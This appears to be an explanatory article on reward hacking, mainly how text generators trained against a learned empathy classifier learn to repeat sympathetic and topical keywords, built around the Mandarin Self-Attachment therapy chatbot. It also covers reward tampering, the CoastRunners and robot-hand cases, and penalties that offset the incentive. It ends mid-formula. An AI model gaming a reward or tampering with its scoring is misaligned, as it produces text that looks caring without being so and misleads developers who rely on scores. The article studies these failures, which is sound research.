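# Reward hacking by keyword repetition in text generators trained on a learned empathy score

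## How a text generator is trained against a learned empathy score

Keyword repetition is a failure that can appear when developers train a language model to write caring replies and use a second model to score how empathetic each reply is. The language model can raise its score by repeating emotional words, and words that match the topic, without writing anything more caring. For example, if a user writes that her father went into hospital last night and that she cannot sleep, a keyword-stuffed reply might be: "I am sorry, so sorry, I understand your pain. Father, hospital, pain, I understand, I am here, I understand your pain." Most of these words also appear in kind replies, which is roughly why a scoring model might rate the text well even though a human reader would not.

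*A Multilingual Virtual Guide for Self-Attachment Technique* (Law, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest account of keyword repetition, which it reports in a Mandarin psychotherapy chatbot. The behaviour requires only common components: a text generator (the language model under training), a scoring model that learned from human ratings, and a procedure that pushes the generator towards text the scoring model rates highly.

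### From human ratings to a reward

Nobody has a formula for empathy, so developers collect human judgements of it. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure. Developers gather texts that people have annotated, fit a scoring function to the annotations, then train the generator to get high scores from that function. Annotators may rate single texts, mark the faulty parts of them, or say which of two texts is better. Law and colleagues used ratings of 0 (not empathetic), 1 (slightly empathetic) and 2 (highly empathetic).

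An empathy classifier is a model trained on labels of this kind. For each text, the training software compares the model's prediction with the human label and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the human label more likely. After enough examples, the classifier can label texts that nobody has rated. Developers test it by holding back part of the annotated set and counting how often its labels match the human ones. The classifier will also label texts unlike any in that set, such as a string of repeated condolences, but a good result on the held-back examples doesn't show that those labels are correct.

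The classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible label, then uses a standard formula to turn the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If the three empathy levels have logits of 0, 1 and 3, the probability of "highly empathetic" is about 84 percent. Raising the last logit to 6 increases the probability to 99 percent, and raising it to 9 increases it to 99.95 percent. The logit has no upper limit, even though the probability can't exceed 100 percent. Law and colleagues used the logit of the "highly empathetic" class.

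The classifier's empathy score becomes part of the reward, which software computes for each text the generator writes and which training tries to raise. This part is called the empathy reward. Other parts often measure fluency or faithfulness to an original message. Faithfulness matters most in empathetic rewriting, the task of rewording a message to show more empathy while keeping its meaning.

Other learned models can replace the classifier. Lambert (2025) describes reward models fitted to people's choices between pairs of replies in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. One of the book's illustrations shows a brisk answer to someone panicking about a presentation and a warmer one that starts by acknowledging the stress. Developers can also use an LLM judge, a large language model that they prompt or train to grade another model's text.

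### The training loop

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, and continues from there. These probabilities determine how likely the model is to write any given text, and training changes them.

Many projects begin with a supervised warm start, in which developers train the generator to imitate examples of good replies before any scoring takes place. Both Pang and colleagues and Law and colleagues did this. A generator that started out producing gibberish would almost never write a reply that the classifier rated highly, so it would have little to learn from in the later stage.

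The later stage is reinforcement learning, in which the generator learns from scores instead of example answers. In Lambert's description, the generator writes a batch of replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the generator's parameters to make the tokens in high-scoring replies more likely. These steps then repeat with the updated generator.

Suppose that in one turn of the loop, the generator writes four replies to the message about the father in hospital. They receive rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the reply that scored 6 happens to contain "I understand" three times. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced an algorithm for such groups, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The average here is 3, so the four replies end up with roughly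 −1.1, −0.5, 0 and +1.6. GRPO applies each reply's figure to every token in it. All three instances of "I understand" become more likely, and so does every comma in the same reply, because the algorithm cannot identify which words earned the 6. If the repetition earned it, repetitive replies will tend to score well in the next batch too, and repetition will become more common. Later batches should undo the increase if the high score had some other cause.

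*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) had earlier introduced PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which removes the incentive to shift any token's probability by more than a set proportion in one round. A common setting is 20 percent, so raising a token's probability from 10 percent brings no further gain beyond 12 percent in that round. GRPO keeps this limit on the incentive. The main difference is that PPO trains an additional model to predict the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group average.

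The cap slows the growth of keyword repetition but doesn't prevent it. Ten rounds of 20 percent growth would multiply a small probability about sixfold. Pang and colleagues treat the choice of algorithm as separate from whether high rewards go to undesirable text. That seems right for keyword repetition, because a better optimiser still maximises the same score.

### Measures and restraints

Since an empathy reward alone might favour strange text, developers usually measure other things as well and restrain the generator in several ways.

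Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to each successive word. If a model gives the four words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, the fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. If an odd third word lowered the 1/8 to 1/2048, the perplexity would rise to 16. Low perplexity shows only that the text was predictable to that particular model, though researchers commonly read it as fluency.

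A Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty reduces the reward as the generator's probabilities move away from those of a fixed starting model, typically the one produced by the warm start. PPO's cap compares the generator only with its own state one round earlier, so drift can build up over many rounds, whereas the KL penalty grows as that drift accumulates. If the generator starts repeating "I understand" where its starting model rarely would, the penalty lowers its reward, even if nobody foresaw that particular phrase.

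A repetition penalty is much narrower. It lowers the reward when a text repeats words or phrases, so it acts on the generator during training. Software that runs trained models often has a setting of the same name, which makes recently used tokens less likely during generation. That setting changes the output but not what the generator has learned.

Researchers test what any such component contributes by removing it and running the experiment again, which is called ablation. Schulman and colleagues did this for PPO's cap on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs on each. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the best result, the version with a 20 percent cap averaged 0.82. The version with neither the cap nor a KL penalty averaged −0.39, which was negative because of a very low score on one task. An ablation is most informative when it reports numbers like these, includes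 several runs, and gives some explanation of what produced the average.

### Reward hacking and its near-synonyms

Reward hacking means gaining a high reward in a way the designers did not intend, without the quality the reward was meant to measure. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats the term as interchangeable with specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective but misses the intended outcome.

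OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example of reward hacking. A program learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. It steered its boat in circles in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that the boat-racing program optimised well and that the fault lay in its score. They add that slight errors in an objective can matter more as algorithms improve, because a strong algorithm may find an intricate solution that a weak one would miss. By the same reasoning, an empathy classifier could look harmless under brief or weak optimisation and fail in a longer training run.

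A reward learned from human feedback can still be hacked. Krakovna and colleagues describe two ways a learned reward can go wrong. The feedback may be mistaken, as when a simulated robot hand hovered between the camera and an object and human evaluators thought it was grasping the object. Or the feedback may be sound, but the reward model may generalise badly from it. Either could happen with an empathy score. Hurried annotators might rate any reply full of feeling words as highly empathetic. Or annotators might rate every reply carefully and sensibly, and the classifier might still learn to score replies by their feeling words. Better annotation would help in the first case but might do little in the second.

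Two other terms overlap with these. Pang and colleagues prefer "reward gaming" for cases where a generator settles on high rewards while producing low-quality text with undesirable patterns. They avoid "reward hacking" because it also covers interference with the reward machinery, which they do not study. Over-optimisation refers to what happens over the course of a training run. *Over Optimization*, Lambert's chapter in the same textbook, describes a run in which the training reward keeps rising while real quality improves for a time and then declines.

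Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An over-optimised generator improves by the measure it trained on, even on new prompts, but that improvement no longer brings it closer to the intended goal. In one of the chapter's examples, a language model repeats rare tokens because quirks in the reward model's training happen to give them high scores. Keyword repetition is easier to explain, since words of sympathy are somewhat related to empathy, and this connection may make the repetition harder to notice in a score report.

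### Gaming a score and tampering with it

A system can also obtain an undeserved reward by interfering with the process that computes it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) reserves the term "reward tampering" for inappropriate influence on the reward process and expressly excludes merely gaming a reward function. Its examples include a program that alters the source code of its reward function and one that corrupts the feedback used to train that function.

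*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division in its benchmark for detecting reward hacking. It classifies overwriting a grading function as reward tampering, and exploiting surface features such as keyword density, formatting and length as output style gaming. In its example of style gaming, a recommendation letter's score depends partly on how many positive words it contains, and the model pads the letter with superlatives instead of giving evidence.

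Keyword repetition belongs in the same category as that letter, because the generator only produces text and doesn't change the classifier's code or parameters. Everitt and colleagues do count feeding misleading information to a reward function as a form of tampering, but they mean giving it a false picture of the state of the world. A reply stuffed with keywords doesn't do this, because an empathy classifier judges the text in front of it and receives that text exactly as the generator wrote it.

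Dharna and colleagues note that a flawed reward signal generally requires changing what earns reward, while loopholes in the training environment require repairing the environment. Locking down the scoring code would not stop the generator from repeating keywords. Adding a repetition penalty, or retraining the classifier on keyword-stuffed replies with low ratings, would at least address the reward signal.

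### The available evidence

Direct evidence of keyword repetition under an empathy reward is thin. Law and colleagues give it one sentence, without figures, about what happened when they removed their repetition penalty. The other evidence is indirect. Mathematical arguments can show which texts a given reward favours, but not whether a training run would find them. Controlled experiments can measure repetition and the effect of a penalty, but their results apply only to the extent that the reward and task resemble an empathy score and a conversation. Comparing empathy-trained systems shows what their designers thought they needed to add to the score, though they may have been guarding against problems they expected as well as ones they had seen. Deployed chatbots provide many real conversations, but outside observers usually cannot see what reward was used in training, so a repeated phrase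 may have come from the reward, the warm-start examples, or the operator's instructions.

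## The reported case: the Self-Attachment therapy chatbots

The Mandarin chatbot guides people through the Self-Attachment Technique, a self-administered therapy that draws on attachment theory. According to this theory, insecure bonds with carers in early childhood can lead to emotional problems in adulthood. Users imagine their adult self caring for their childhood self, often with a childhood photograph in front of them, and practise 20 exercises meant to build the secure bond they may have lacked.

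Law and colleagues, at Imperial College London, presented the chatbot at a conference in 2022. It follows a fixed plan. It asks how the user feels, sorts the answer into one of four emotions, asks follow-up questions and recommends exercises. An earlier English version had a stock of replies for each step. The team translated these into Mandarin and trained a language model to produce more empathetic versions of the blander ones. The model generated its replies in advance, and the chatbot used only those that the team had approved.

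### The ratings and the two classifiers

*An Empathetic AI Coach for Self-Attachment Therapy* (Alazraki, Ghachem and colleagues, 2021) describes EmpatheticPersonas, the dataset used to train the English chatbot. To collect it, crowd workers reworded plain lines from the chatbot's script for someone in a given emotional state. Law and colleagues count 2,144 rewritings of 45 lines, one more rewriting than the English paper reports. One rewriting opens with sympathy ("That's tough"), asks whether the event was recent, and ends by assuring the user that their feelings are valid.

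Of these rewritings, 1,100 have an empathy rating from 0 to 2. Three people rated each one, two of them volunteers who had worked in healthcare, and the majority label became the final rating. If all three gave different ratings, the rewriting got a 1. Alazraki (2021) writes in *A deep-learning assisted empathetic guide for self-attachment therapy*, the master's thesis behind the English chatbot, that the annotators were "rarely in agreement". A rating of 1 can therefore mean either mild empathy or disagreement among the annotators, and many of the other ratings probably come from a two-to-one vote.

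Alazraki also tried a simple classifier that weighs how often each word occurs. It matched the human rating on 66 percent of held-back texts, against 80 percent for the best neural model. Its macro-averaged F1 was also 66 percent, while a classifier that always gives the same label cannot get above 33 percent, so lopsided ratings don't explain the result. Word choice alone therefore predicts a good part of the empathy rating in this dataset. Rewritings of two or more sentences also had higher average ratings than single sentences, so length is another clue. A keyword-stuffed reply could have both the favoured words and the extra length.

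For the Mandarin version, Law and colleagues ran the dataset through Google Translate and corrected the result by hand in two rounds. They then trained XLM-R, a multilingual language model, on the rated texts to classify empathy, and the resulting classifier reached 90 percent accuracy. They do not give the size of the test set. Alazraki had tested the English classifiers on a tenth of the rated texts, about 110, and on a test set of that size the Mandarin classifier would have made about 11 errors.

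Law and colleagues trained a second classifier to recognise the meaning of a rewriting by identifying the base utterance behind it. Its accuracy was 96 percent.

### The reward formulas

The generator was a Chinese version of GPT-2. Law and colleagues warm-started it with supervised training and then trained it with PPO. For the warm start, they cited work on PARTNER, an earlier system for empathetic rewriting, among other work.

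The empathy reward was the empathy classifier's logit for "highly empathetic". The semantic reward was the second classifier's logit for the correct base utterance, so it rose when the classifier could easily recognise a rewriting as a version of that utterance. Law and colleagues calculated a fluency reward as follows:

fluency reward = 1/perplexity − repetition penalty

They then combined the three:

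total reward = (empathy weight × empathy reward) + (fluency weight × fluency reward) + (semantic weight × semantic reward)

The repetition penalty subtracts from the fluency reward for every repeated word in a rewriting. It excludes stop words, very common words like "the" and "and" in English, because almost any ordinary text repeats them. If a rewriting has a perplexity of 20 and repeats three other words, and each repeat lowers the reward by 0.01, its fluency reward is 1/20 − 3 × 0.01 = 0.02. A perplexity of 20 is realistic, since the translated dataset averaged between 18 and 20.

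Mandarin is written without spaces between words, so software must split the text into words before it can count repeats. Law and colleagues do not explain how theirs did this, or whether a word that appears four times receives a larger penalty than one that appears twice. The penalty applies to each rewriting separately, so two replies could share the same stock phrase without adding to the penalty.

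Law and colleagues included the semantic and fluency rewards partly to keep the generator from exploiting the empathy reward, so they had considered reward hacking, at least in general terms, when they designed the system. They warn that without the semantic reward, the generator might produce highly empathetic text that had lost the original meaning. They added the fluency reward to prevent empathetic but incoherent or ungrammatical text.

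### Training without the repetition penalty

Law and colleagues report the keyword repetition in a single sentence. When they tried to remove the repetition penalty, the model exploited both the semantic reward and the empathy reward "by repeating keywords/empathetic terms".

Topical keywords presumably raised the semantic reward and empathetic terms raised the empathy reward, although Law and colleagues do not match the terms to the rewards. As an invented example, if the base utterance asks whether a painful event was recent, a text that exploits both rewards might read, "Recent, was it recent, so sorry, your feelings, recent, so sorry." The semantic reward was meant to keep empathetic text on topic, but it became another reward to exploit, since a classifier could probably still identify the base utterance from text like this.

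Removing the penalty should have left the 1/perplexity part of the fluency reward in place. If it did, rewarding predictable text was not enough to prevent the repetition, at least with the weights the team used.

Law and colleagues print no sample of the repetitive text and give no repetition rates with or without the repetition penalty. They also leave out the size of that penalty, the three weights, the number of training runs, and whether they used a KL penalty. Without the weights and the size of the repetition penalty, nobody can work out how much a repeated word reduced the reward, or how large a penalty another team would need. If the training included a KL penalty, it did not prevent the repetition; otherwise, the case provides no evidence on whether one would have been enough.

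It is also unclear whether this was a planned ablation or something the team noticed while adjusting the system. "Exploit" is the team's interpretation, and they don't report the reward scores of the repetitive texts. Small language models sometimes fall into loops without any reward for doing so, so repetition alone would not prove reward hacking. But the repeated words were keywords and empathetic terms, which one would expect the two classifiers to favour, so reward hacking is a more likely explanation than an ordinary loop.

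The sentence is decent evidence that keyword repetition can happen under an empathy reward, since the team trained the model, saw its output, and had no obvious reason to report a fault that wasn't there. It is poor evidence on anything quantitative, including how often the repetition occurred and whether the penalty eliminated it or only reduced it.

### Unstable runs and the supervised alternative

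Law and colleagues describe their reinforcement learning method as extremely sensitive. Training runs had very different outcomes, which they attribute to the randomness in PPO. Performance also varied significantly with the three weights, which made the system difficult to tune.

Both remarks weaken the evidence from the ablation. If the team removed the penalty in only one run, some of the change may have been due to chance. Several runs with the same weights would have addressed that problem, but the result might still not hold for other weights. For example, a generator with a smaller empathy weight would have gained less reward from repeating words of sympathy.

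The team responded to the instability by building a supervised alternative. They gave a GPT-2 model the user's emotional state and a low-empathy utterance, and trained it to produce a high-empathy one from the data. The empathy classifier still influenced training, because at each step it scored the model's own output and the team added a second loss (a number that training tries to reduce) that was small when the output scored as highly empathetic. Law and colleagues mention no repetition penalty in this version.

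The supervised model probably repeated keywords less anyway, because it had a complete example reply to imitate each time and the classifier's influence faded as the classifier's confidence grew. In the earlier example with three empathy levels, raising the top logit from 6 to 9 moved the probability of "highly empathetic" from 99 to 99.95 percent. That change lowers the supervised loss by only about 0.01, but it would raise the empathy reward in reinforcement learning by 3. Adding a tenth "I understand" would therefore have reduced the supervised loss very little. This is only a prediction, because Law and colleagues do not report how repetitive either model was.

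### What the user trial measured

Before users saw any replies from either model, the team kept only those that the empathy classifier scored highly, then read through them for toxic or distressing content, such as references to violence or self-harm. They found no such content in the final model's output.

The classifier check would probably have let keyword-stuffed replies through, since it used the same kind of score that had rewarded them. A person reading the replies would surely have noticed repetition like that in the invented example above, but Law and colleagues describe searching for harmful content and do not mention rejecting replies for repetition.

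The three trials had 42 participants in total, aged 25 to 60 and all fluent in Mandarin and English. They used the chatbot once a day for five days, then rated their agreement with various statements in a questionnaire. Separate trials used replies from reinforcement learning and replies from the supervised model. Law and colleagues compare both with an earlier trial of the English chatbot.

| Participants who agreed that the chatbot was | Reinforcement learning | Supervised | English chatbot |
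|---|---|---|---|
| highly empathetic | 85% | 86% | 88% |
| fluent and natural-sounding | 96% | 77% | not asked |
| engaging | 85% | 93% | 69% |

Law and colleagues give the group sizes as 13, 14 and 27, which add up to 54 instead of 42. It seems likely that 27 people rated the reinforcement-learning replies, because 96 percent is 26 people out of 27, and no whole number of people out of 13 or 14 comes to 96 percent. The supervised results fit a group of 13 or 14. If the groups had 27 and 13 people, one person in 27 did not agree that the reinforcement-learning replies were fluent, compared with three in 13 for the supervised ones. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 9 percent of the time.

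Whatever the group sizes were, the trial can't test the repetition penalty, because nobody in it saw replies from a generator trained without the penalty. The two Mandarin versions came from different training methods, so their difference in fluency can't be attributed to the penalty. The team's checks may also have removed bad replies from either version. Results on the empathy question barely differed between the systems, even though people had written every sentence in the English chatbot's replies, so the question might not detect a moderate amount of repetition either.

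### The penalty's origin in the English chatbot

Law and colleagues adapted their fluency reward from Alazraki and colleagues' English chatbot, which already penalised repetition. Both rewards are the inverse of perplexity minus a penalty for repeated words. The Mandarin paper does not give the size of the penalty, but Alazraki and colleagues subtracted 0.01 for each repeated word, excluding stop words. They first reduced words to their dictionary forms so that "feeling" and "feelings" would count as the same word.

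The researchers added the penalty to discourage repetitive replies that came from how they built their dataset, not to prevent reward hacking. To get more replies out of a small dataset, they cut the rewritings into sentences and joined these in new combinations, which turned 2,143 rewritings into 94,993 replies. Some combinations were bound to be repetitive, for example when two sentences from different people expressed sorrow in the same words. The penalty made the chatbot less likely to choose those.

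For each reply, the English chatbot drew 15 candidates at random and used the one with the highest score; the score was not used to train a generator. This selection could favour a somewhat repetitive reply if one was among the 15, but it could not create a string of keywords that nobody had written. Reinforcement learning can produce such a string because it changes the generator itself.

The published numbers are enough to estimate how well the English score would have resisted keyword repetition if someone had used it for training. Alazraki and colleagues divided the fluency score by 0.16, the highest value in their collection of replies, replaced any negative result with zero, and gave it a weight of 0.75. The empathy score could be 0, 0.5 or 1 and had a weight of 1. A third score measured how much a reply differed from the chatbot's previous ones and had a weight of 2.

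A reply with a perplexity of 20 has a fluency score of 0.05 before any penalty. Five repeated words reduce that to zero, which lowers the reply's total score by about 0.23 points after the division and the weighting. Further repetition can't lower the fluency score any more. Moving up one empathy level adds 0.5 points, so if repetition moved the reply up a level, the total score would rise however many words the reply repeated, as long as the third score stayed the same. This hardly mattered when the chatbot was choosing among 15 combinations of human-written sentences, but it would have been a serious weakness in training.

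The Mandarin version changed both sides of this trade-off. Its fluency formula shows no lower limit at zero, so each additional repeat presumably kept lowering the fluency score. But its empathy reward had no upper limit, because Law and colleagues replaced the three fixed levels with a logit. Their training reward also had no equivalent of the third score. The net effect of these changes depends on the weights and the size of the penalty, which they did not publish.

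### The Farsi successor

*From Words and Exercises to Wellness* (Elahimanesh, Salehi and colleagues, 2023) describes a Farsi chatbot for the same therapy. Three of the Mandarin paper's authors also worked on it. The team again used PPO to train a generator, a Farsi version of GPT-2, to rewrite utterances more empathetically. They kept the empathy, semantic and fluency rewards, and describe several other restraints in more detail than the Mandarin paper does.

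One was a KL penalty, which the team calculated against a reference copy of the generator to discourage abrupt changes. They describe their method as similar to the Mandarin one with a single addition, a new similarity reward, and do not list the KL penalty as new. This weakly suggests that the Mandarin system had a KL penalty too.

Elahimanesh and colleagues added the similarity reward after finding that the Farsi generator strayed from its input more than the Mandarin one had, and that the semantic reward alone could not prevent this. They used another language model to convert the original utterance and the rewriting into lists of numbers that represent their content, then rewarded the generator when the two lists were similar.

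Their semantic classifier was almost 97 percent accurate, so the drift shows how a classifier can do well in testing and still be too weak as a reward. The drift may be related to the Mandarin case, in which the generator exploited the semantic reward by repeating keywords. However, Elahimanesh and colleagues do not describe what the straying texts looked like and report no keyword repetition. It is also unclear how well a similarity reward would resist keyword repetition, since repeating words from the input might make the output look more like it.

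The team also rescaled the empathy, semantic and fluency rewards to between −1 and 1. Without this step, a logit of 6 would outweigh an inverse perplexity of 0.05 unless the weights compensated. Rescaling could also limit the gain from repeating keywords, depending on how the team set the top of the scale. If it was a fixed value that no reward could exceed, a generator that reached it would gain nothing from more repetition. If the team recalculated the scale for each batch of texts, the most extreme text in a batch would still get the highest reward. Elahimanesh and colleagues don't specify which they did, and they don't report the weights, which they tuned by hand.

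The Farsi paper refers readers to the Mandarin paper for the fluency formula, so the Farsi reward probably included the repetition penalty. The Farsi paper reports no experiment without that penalty. Training also used a KL penalty, a similarity reward and rescaling, so the absence of reported keyword repetition shows little about what any one of these measures contributed.

The trained generator produced a pool of 152,000 utterances. In a ten-day study with 51 volunteers, the chatbot drew its replies from this pool, half the time at random and otherwise by choosing the one closest to the conversation so far. On average, the volunteers rated it 7.34 out of 10 for empathy and 7.58 for engagement. Four complained of rigid answers, and three wanted more empathy. Elahimanesh and colleagues acknowledge that ten days may be too short to show whether the chatbot becomes repetitive over time. A penalty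 on repeated words within a single reply would not prevent that kind of repetition.

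## Theory: why repeated keywords score well and how a penalty offsets them

Law and colleagues report that their generator repeated keywords after they removed the repetition penalty, but they don't explain why the two classifiers scored such text highly. Four features of the reward probably combined to make repetition score well. Text classifiers depend heavily on individual words. Their training examples contain almost no keyword-stuffed text, so they don't learn to score it low. The reward uses raw logits, which keep growing where probabilities would level off. The perplexity part of the fluency reward is too small to discourage repetition, and some kinds of repetition even increase it.

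### Classifiers lean on individual words

The simplest text classifiers ignore word order. They give every word a weight and add up the weights:

logit = constant + (weight of first word × its count) + (weight of second word × its count) + …

If "sorry" has a weight of 0.8, every "sorry" adds 0.8 to the logit, even the twentieth. Alazraki's word-frequency classifier, which matched 66 percent of the human empathy ratings, worked roughly this way.

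XLM-R, the model behind the Mandarin classifiers, processes each word in the context of the others, so it could learn to give a reply a lower score for a fifth "sorry". Experiments on closely related models suggest that they often learn something closer to word counting. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers for several standard language tasks, picked sentences that the classifiers labelled correctly, and shuffled their words. In five of the six tasks with two possible labels, 75 to 90 percent of the labels stayed correct. For sentiment (whether a film review is positive or negative), the figure was 84 percent, and the classifiers' average confidence fell only from 99 to 96 percent.

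The sixth task asked whether a sentence was grammatical. Shuffling cut accuracy to about 51 percent, close to guessing, because the classifiers labelled most of the shuffled sentences unacceptable. Models of this type can therefore detect scrambled text when their training labels depend on word order. Pham and colleagues also tried extra training that made a model more sensitive to word order. This improved results on most tasks but not on sentiment, where the words alone are apparently enough to decide most cases. Empathy ratings may well be similar. *ShufText* (2021) tested a wider range of classifiers and also found that shuffling often had little effect. The median probability of the original label stayed above 0.85 in most cases.

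Shuffling a sentence doesn't change how often each word appears, so these results don't show that extra words raise a score. Work on adversarial triggers comes closer to showing this. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for short strings that change a classifier's label when placed in front of almost any text. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" before positive film reviews reduced a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86 to 29 percent. The best three-word string for making negative reviews look positive, "comedy comedy blutarsky", repeats a word and reduced accuracy from 87 to 24 percent. Longer strings had more effect. In the positive-to-negative attack, one word reduced accuracy to 46 percent and ten words reduced it to 13 percent.

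Wallace and colleagues had to ban ordinary sentiment words from the search because it could otherwise return trivial answers such as "amazing". A generator trained on an empathy reward has no such ban, so it can use the obvious words. *MINIMAL* (2021) builds texts to represent each class of a sentiment classifier, using only the classifier and no human examples. Those texts consist mostly of words that fit the class.

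None of these experiments used an empathy classifier. The trigger search also relied on the classifier's gradients, whereas a generator in reinforcement learning receives only scores. The experiments still make it likely that an empathy classifier responds strongly to words of sympathy. They provide less evidence about how much a second or third copy of the same word adds to the score, which determines whether repetition is rewarded.

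### What the rated texts leave out

People who write a sympathetic message seldom produce a string of keywords. The crowd workers behind the EmpatheticPersonas dataset were rewording a chatbot's lines for someone in distress, and probably few of them wrote "sorry" five times in a row. Suppose that every rated text contains "sorry" at most once, and that the texts with it tend to have higher ratings. One classifier might add to its score for each "sorry", while another might add for the first and subtract for every later one. The two classifiers would give the same label as each other on every rated text, so neither training nor testing on held-back texts would reveal the difference. The simple classifier with one weight per word can only learn the first pattern. A neural classifier could learn either, but nothing in the training data would favor the second.

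Pang and colleagues list this kind of gap among the ways a learned reward goes wrong, and mention an earlier negotiation agent that began to produce incomprehensible sentences, which its reward function did not address. Coincidental patterns in the rated data are another cause they list. They suggest that if every rated translation containing "united nations" happened to be good, a translation model might write that phrase in almost every output, surrounded by gibberish.

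Keyword repetition probably has both causes. In the rated texts, "sorry" does go with empathy, so the classifier learns that connection, and no text shows where it fails. Reinforcement learning then keeps changing what the generator writes, moving it towards texts where the connection fails. The problem might never arise for a reward function that only graded human messages.

### A reward without a ceiling

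A classifier that overrates repetition would do limited damage if its score soon levelled off, as a probability does. When the probability of "highly empathetic" is p, a small increase in its logit raises the probability by about p × (1 − p) times that increase. In the earlier example with three empathy levels, this rate falls from about 0.13 when the top logit is 3 to below 0.0005 when it is 9. If the reward is the logit itself, the rate is always 1, so the reward does not level off.

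Using the logit as the reward has another weakness. A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits, so logits of 0, 1 and 3 give the same probabilities as 5, 6 and 8. The classifier's training compares only probabilities with labels, so it doesn't directly control an amount added to all three logits. But a reward equal to the top logit would rise from 3 to 8. A generator could therefore increase its reward by finding text that raises all three logits together, even though the classifier would be no more confident that the text is empathetic. Subtracting the average of the other two logits would prevent this, although the reward would still have no upper limit.

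Using the probability as the reward should help, but less so if nothing else enters the reward. GRPO, the algorithm that compares replies within a group, divides by the group's standard deviation, so four replies with probabilities of 0.9990, 0.9992, 0.9994 and 0.9996 would then get the same adjusted scores as four replies with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. This rescaling would restore much of the incentive that the ceiling had removed. When other parts of the reward also vary, they account for most of the standard deviation, and tiny differences in probability have little effect on the adjusted scores.

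### Why perplexity is a weak deterrent

Apart from the repetition penalty, the Mandarin fluency reward was just the inverse of perplexity. Perplexity is at least 1, its value when the language model predicts every word with certainty, so the inverse is at most 1. Real text scores far lower, about 0.05 for a typical sentence in the Mandarin dataset.

Suppose the generator replaces a normal sentence with a jumble of keywords, and the perplexity rises from 20 to 1,000. The inverse perplexity drops from 0.05 to 0.001. With equal weights, this lowers the reward by 0.049, and the drop could never exceed 0.05 however bad the text became. An increase of 0.1 in the empathy logit would more than offset it. If the reward used the negative logarithm of perplexity, the same change would lower it by 3.9.

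Repeating whole phrases presents a different problem, because it can lower perplexity. Holtzman and colleagues found in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) that language models tend to give a phrase a higher probability each time it recurs. The effect on the fluency reward can be large. If a ten-word sentence with a perplexity of 20 is followed by a copy in which each word has a probability of 1/2, the perplexity of the whole text is the square root of 20 × 2, or about 6.3, and the inverse rises from 0.05 to 0.16. If each word of a third copy has a probability of 0.8, perplexity falls to 3.7 and the inverse rises to 0.27. These probabilities are invented, but any phrase that becomes easier to predict as it repeats will raise the reward.

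Jumbled keywords lower the generator's reward by at most 0.05, while a repeated sentence can raise it by several times that amount. A logarithm would penalize the jumbled keywords heavily but would also reward the repeated sentence. In either version, the repetition penalty is the only part of the fluency reward that can penalize repetition heavily, because it grows with every repeat.

### The break-even point

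The reward formula shows how large that cost has to be. Adding one more copy of a word can change all three parts of the reward, so the net effect is:

change in reward = (empathy weight × gain in empathy logit) + (semantic weight × gain in semantic logit) + (fluency weight × gain in 1/perplexity) − (fluency weight × penalty for the repeat)

Repeating a keyword stops increasing the reward when the penalty exceeds the sum of the other three terms. Any of those three can be negative, as when jumbled text raises perplexity. A topical keyword might increase both logits, and the penalty must then outweigh the two gains combined.

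The repetition penalty is multiplied by the fluency weight, so a developer who lowers that weight because the replies seem stilted also weakens the penalty, perhaps without intending to. This could partly explain why Law and colleagues found their system so sensitive to its weights.

In an invented example, a reply already contains one "sorry". A second would add 0.9 to the empathy logit, and a third another 0.5. All weights are 1, and the semantic logit and perplexity stay the same. The table gives the reward relative to the reply with one "sorry".

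| Penalty per repeat | One "sorry" | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | +0.90 | +1.40 |
| 0.01 | 0 | +0.89 | +1.38 |
| 0.6 | 0 | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.60 |

Without a penalty, the two extra words raise the score by 1.4. A penalty of 1 per repeat turns that gain into a loss of 0.6. A penalty of 0.01, which Alazraki and colleagues used to select replies in the English chatbot, would barely reduce a gain this large.

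A penalty of 0.6 per repeat prevents a third "sorry", but two still score higher than one. If each repeat adds less than the one before, the generator should keep repeating until the next gain falls below the penalty. A moderate penalty would therefore reduce repetition without eliminating it, because some repeats would still raise the classifier's score by more than the penalty. In this example, the penalty must exceed 0.9, the gain from the first repeat, to make a single "sorry" the best choice.

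Checking one repeat at a time doesn't always show whether a penalty removes the gain from repetition. If the second "sorry" added 0.5 and the third added 2, a penalty of 1 per repeat would make adding only the second lower the total score by 0.5, but adding both would still raise it by 0.5. A classifier could behave like this if its score jumped once a text contained enough sympathetic words. The generator would then have to produce both extra words in the same reply by chance before training could reinforce them.

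### What a KL penalty adds

A KL penalty acts on the same trade-off from the other side, by charging for text that the starting model would rarely write. Pang and colleagues give the usual objective. Training maximises the average of

reward − β × (log of the text's probability under the generator − log of its probability under the starting model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible generator for this objective has a simple formula. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one text to another can't bring any gain, so the quantity above must have the same value for every text. Solving for the generator's probability gives:

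optimal probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

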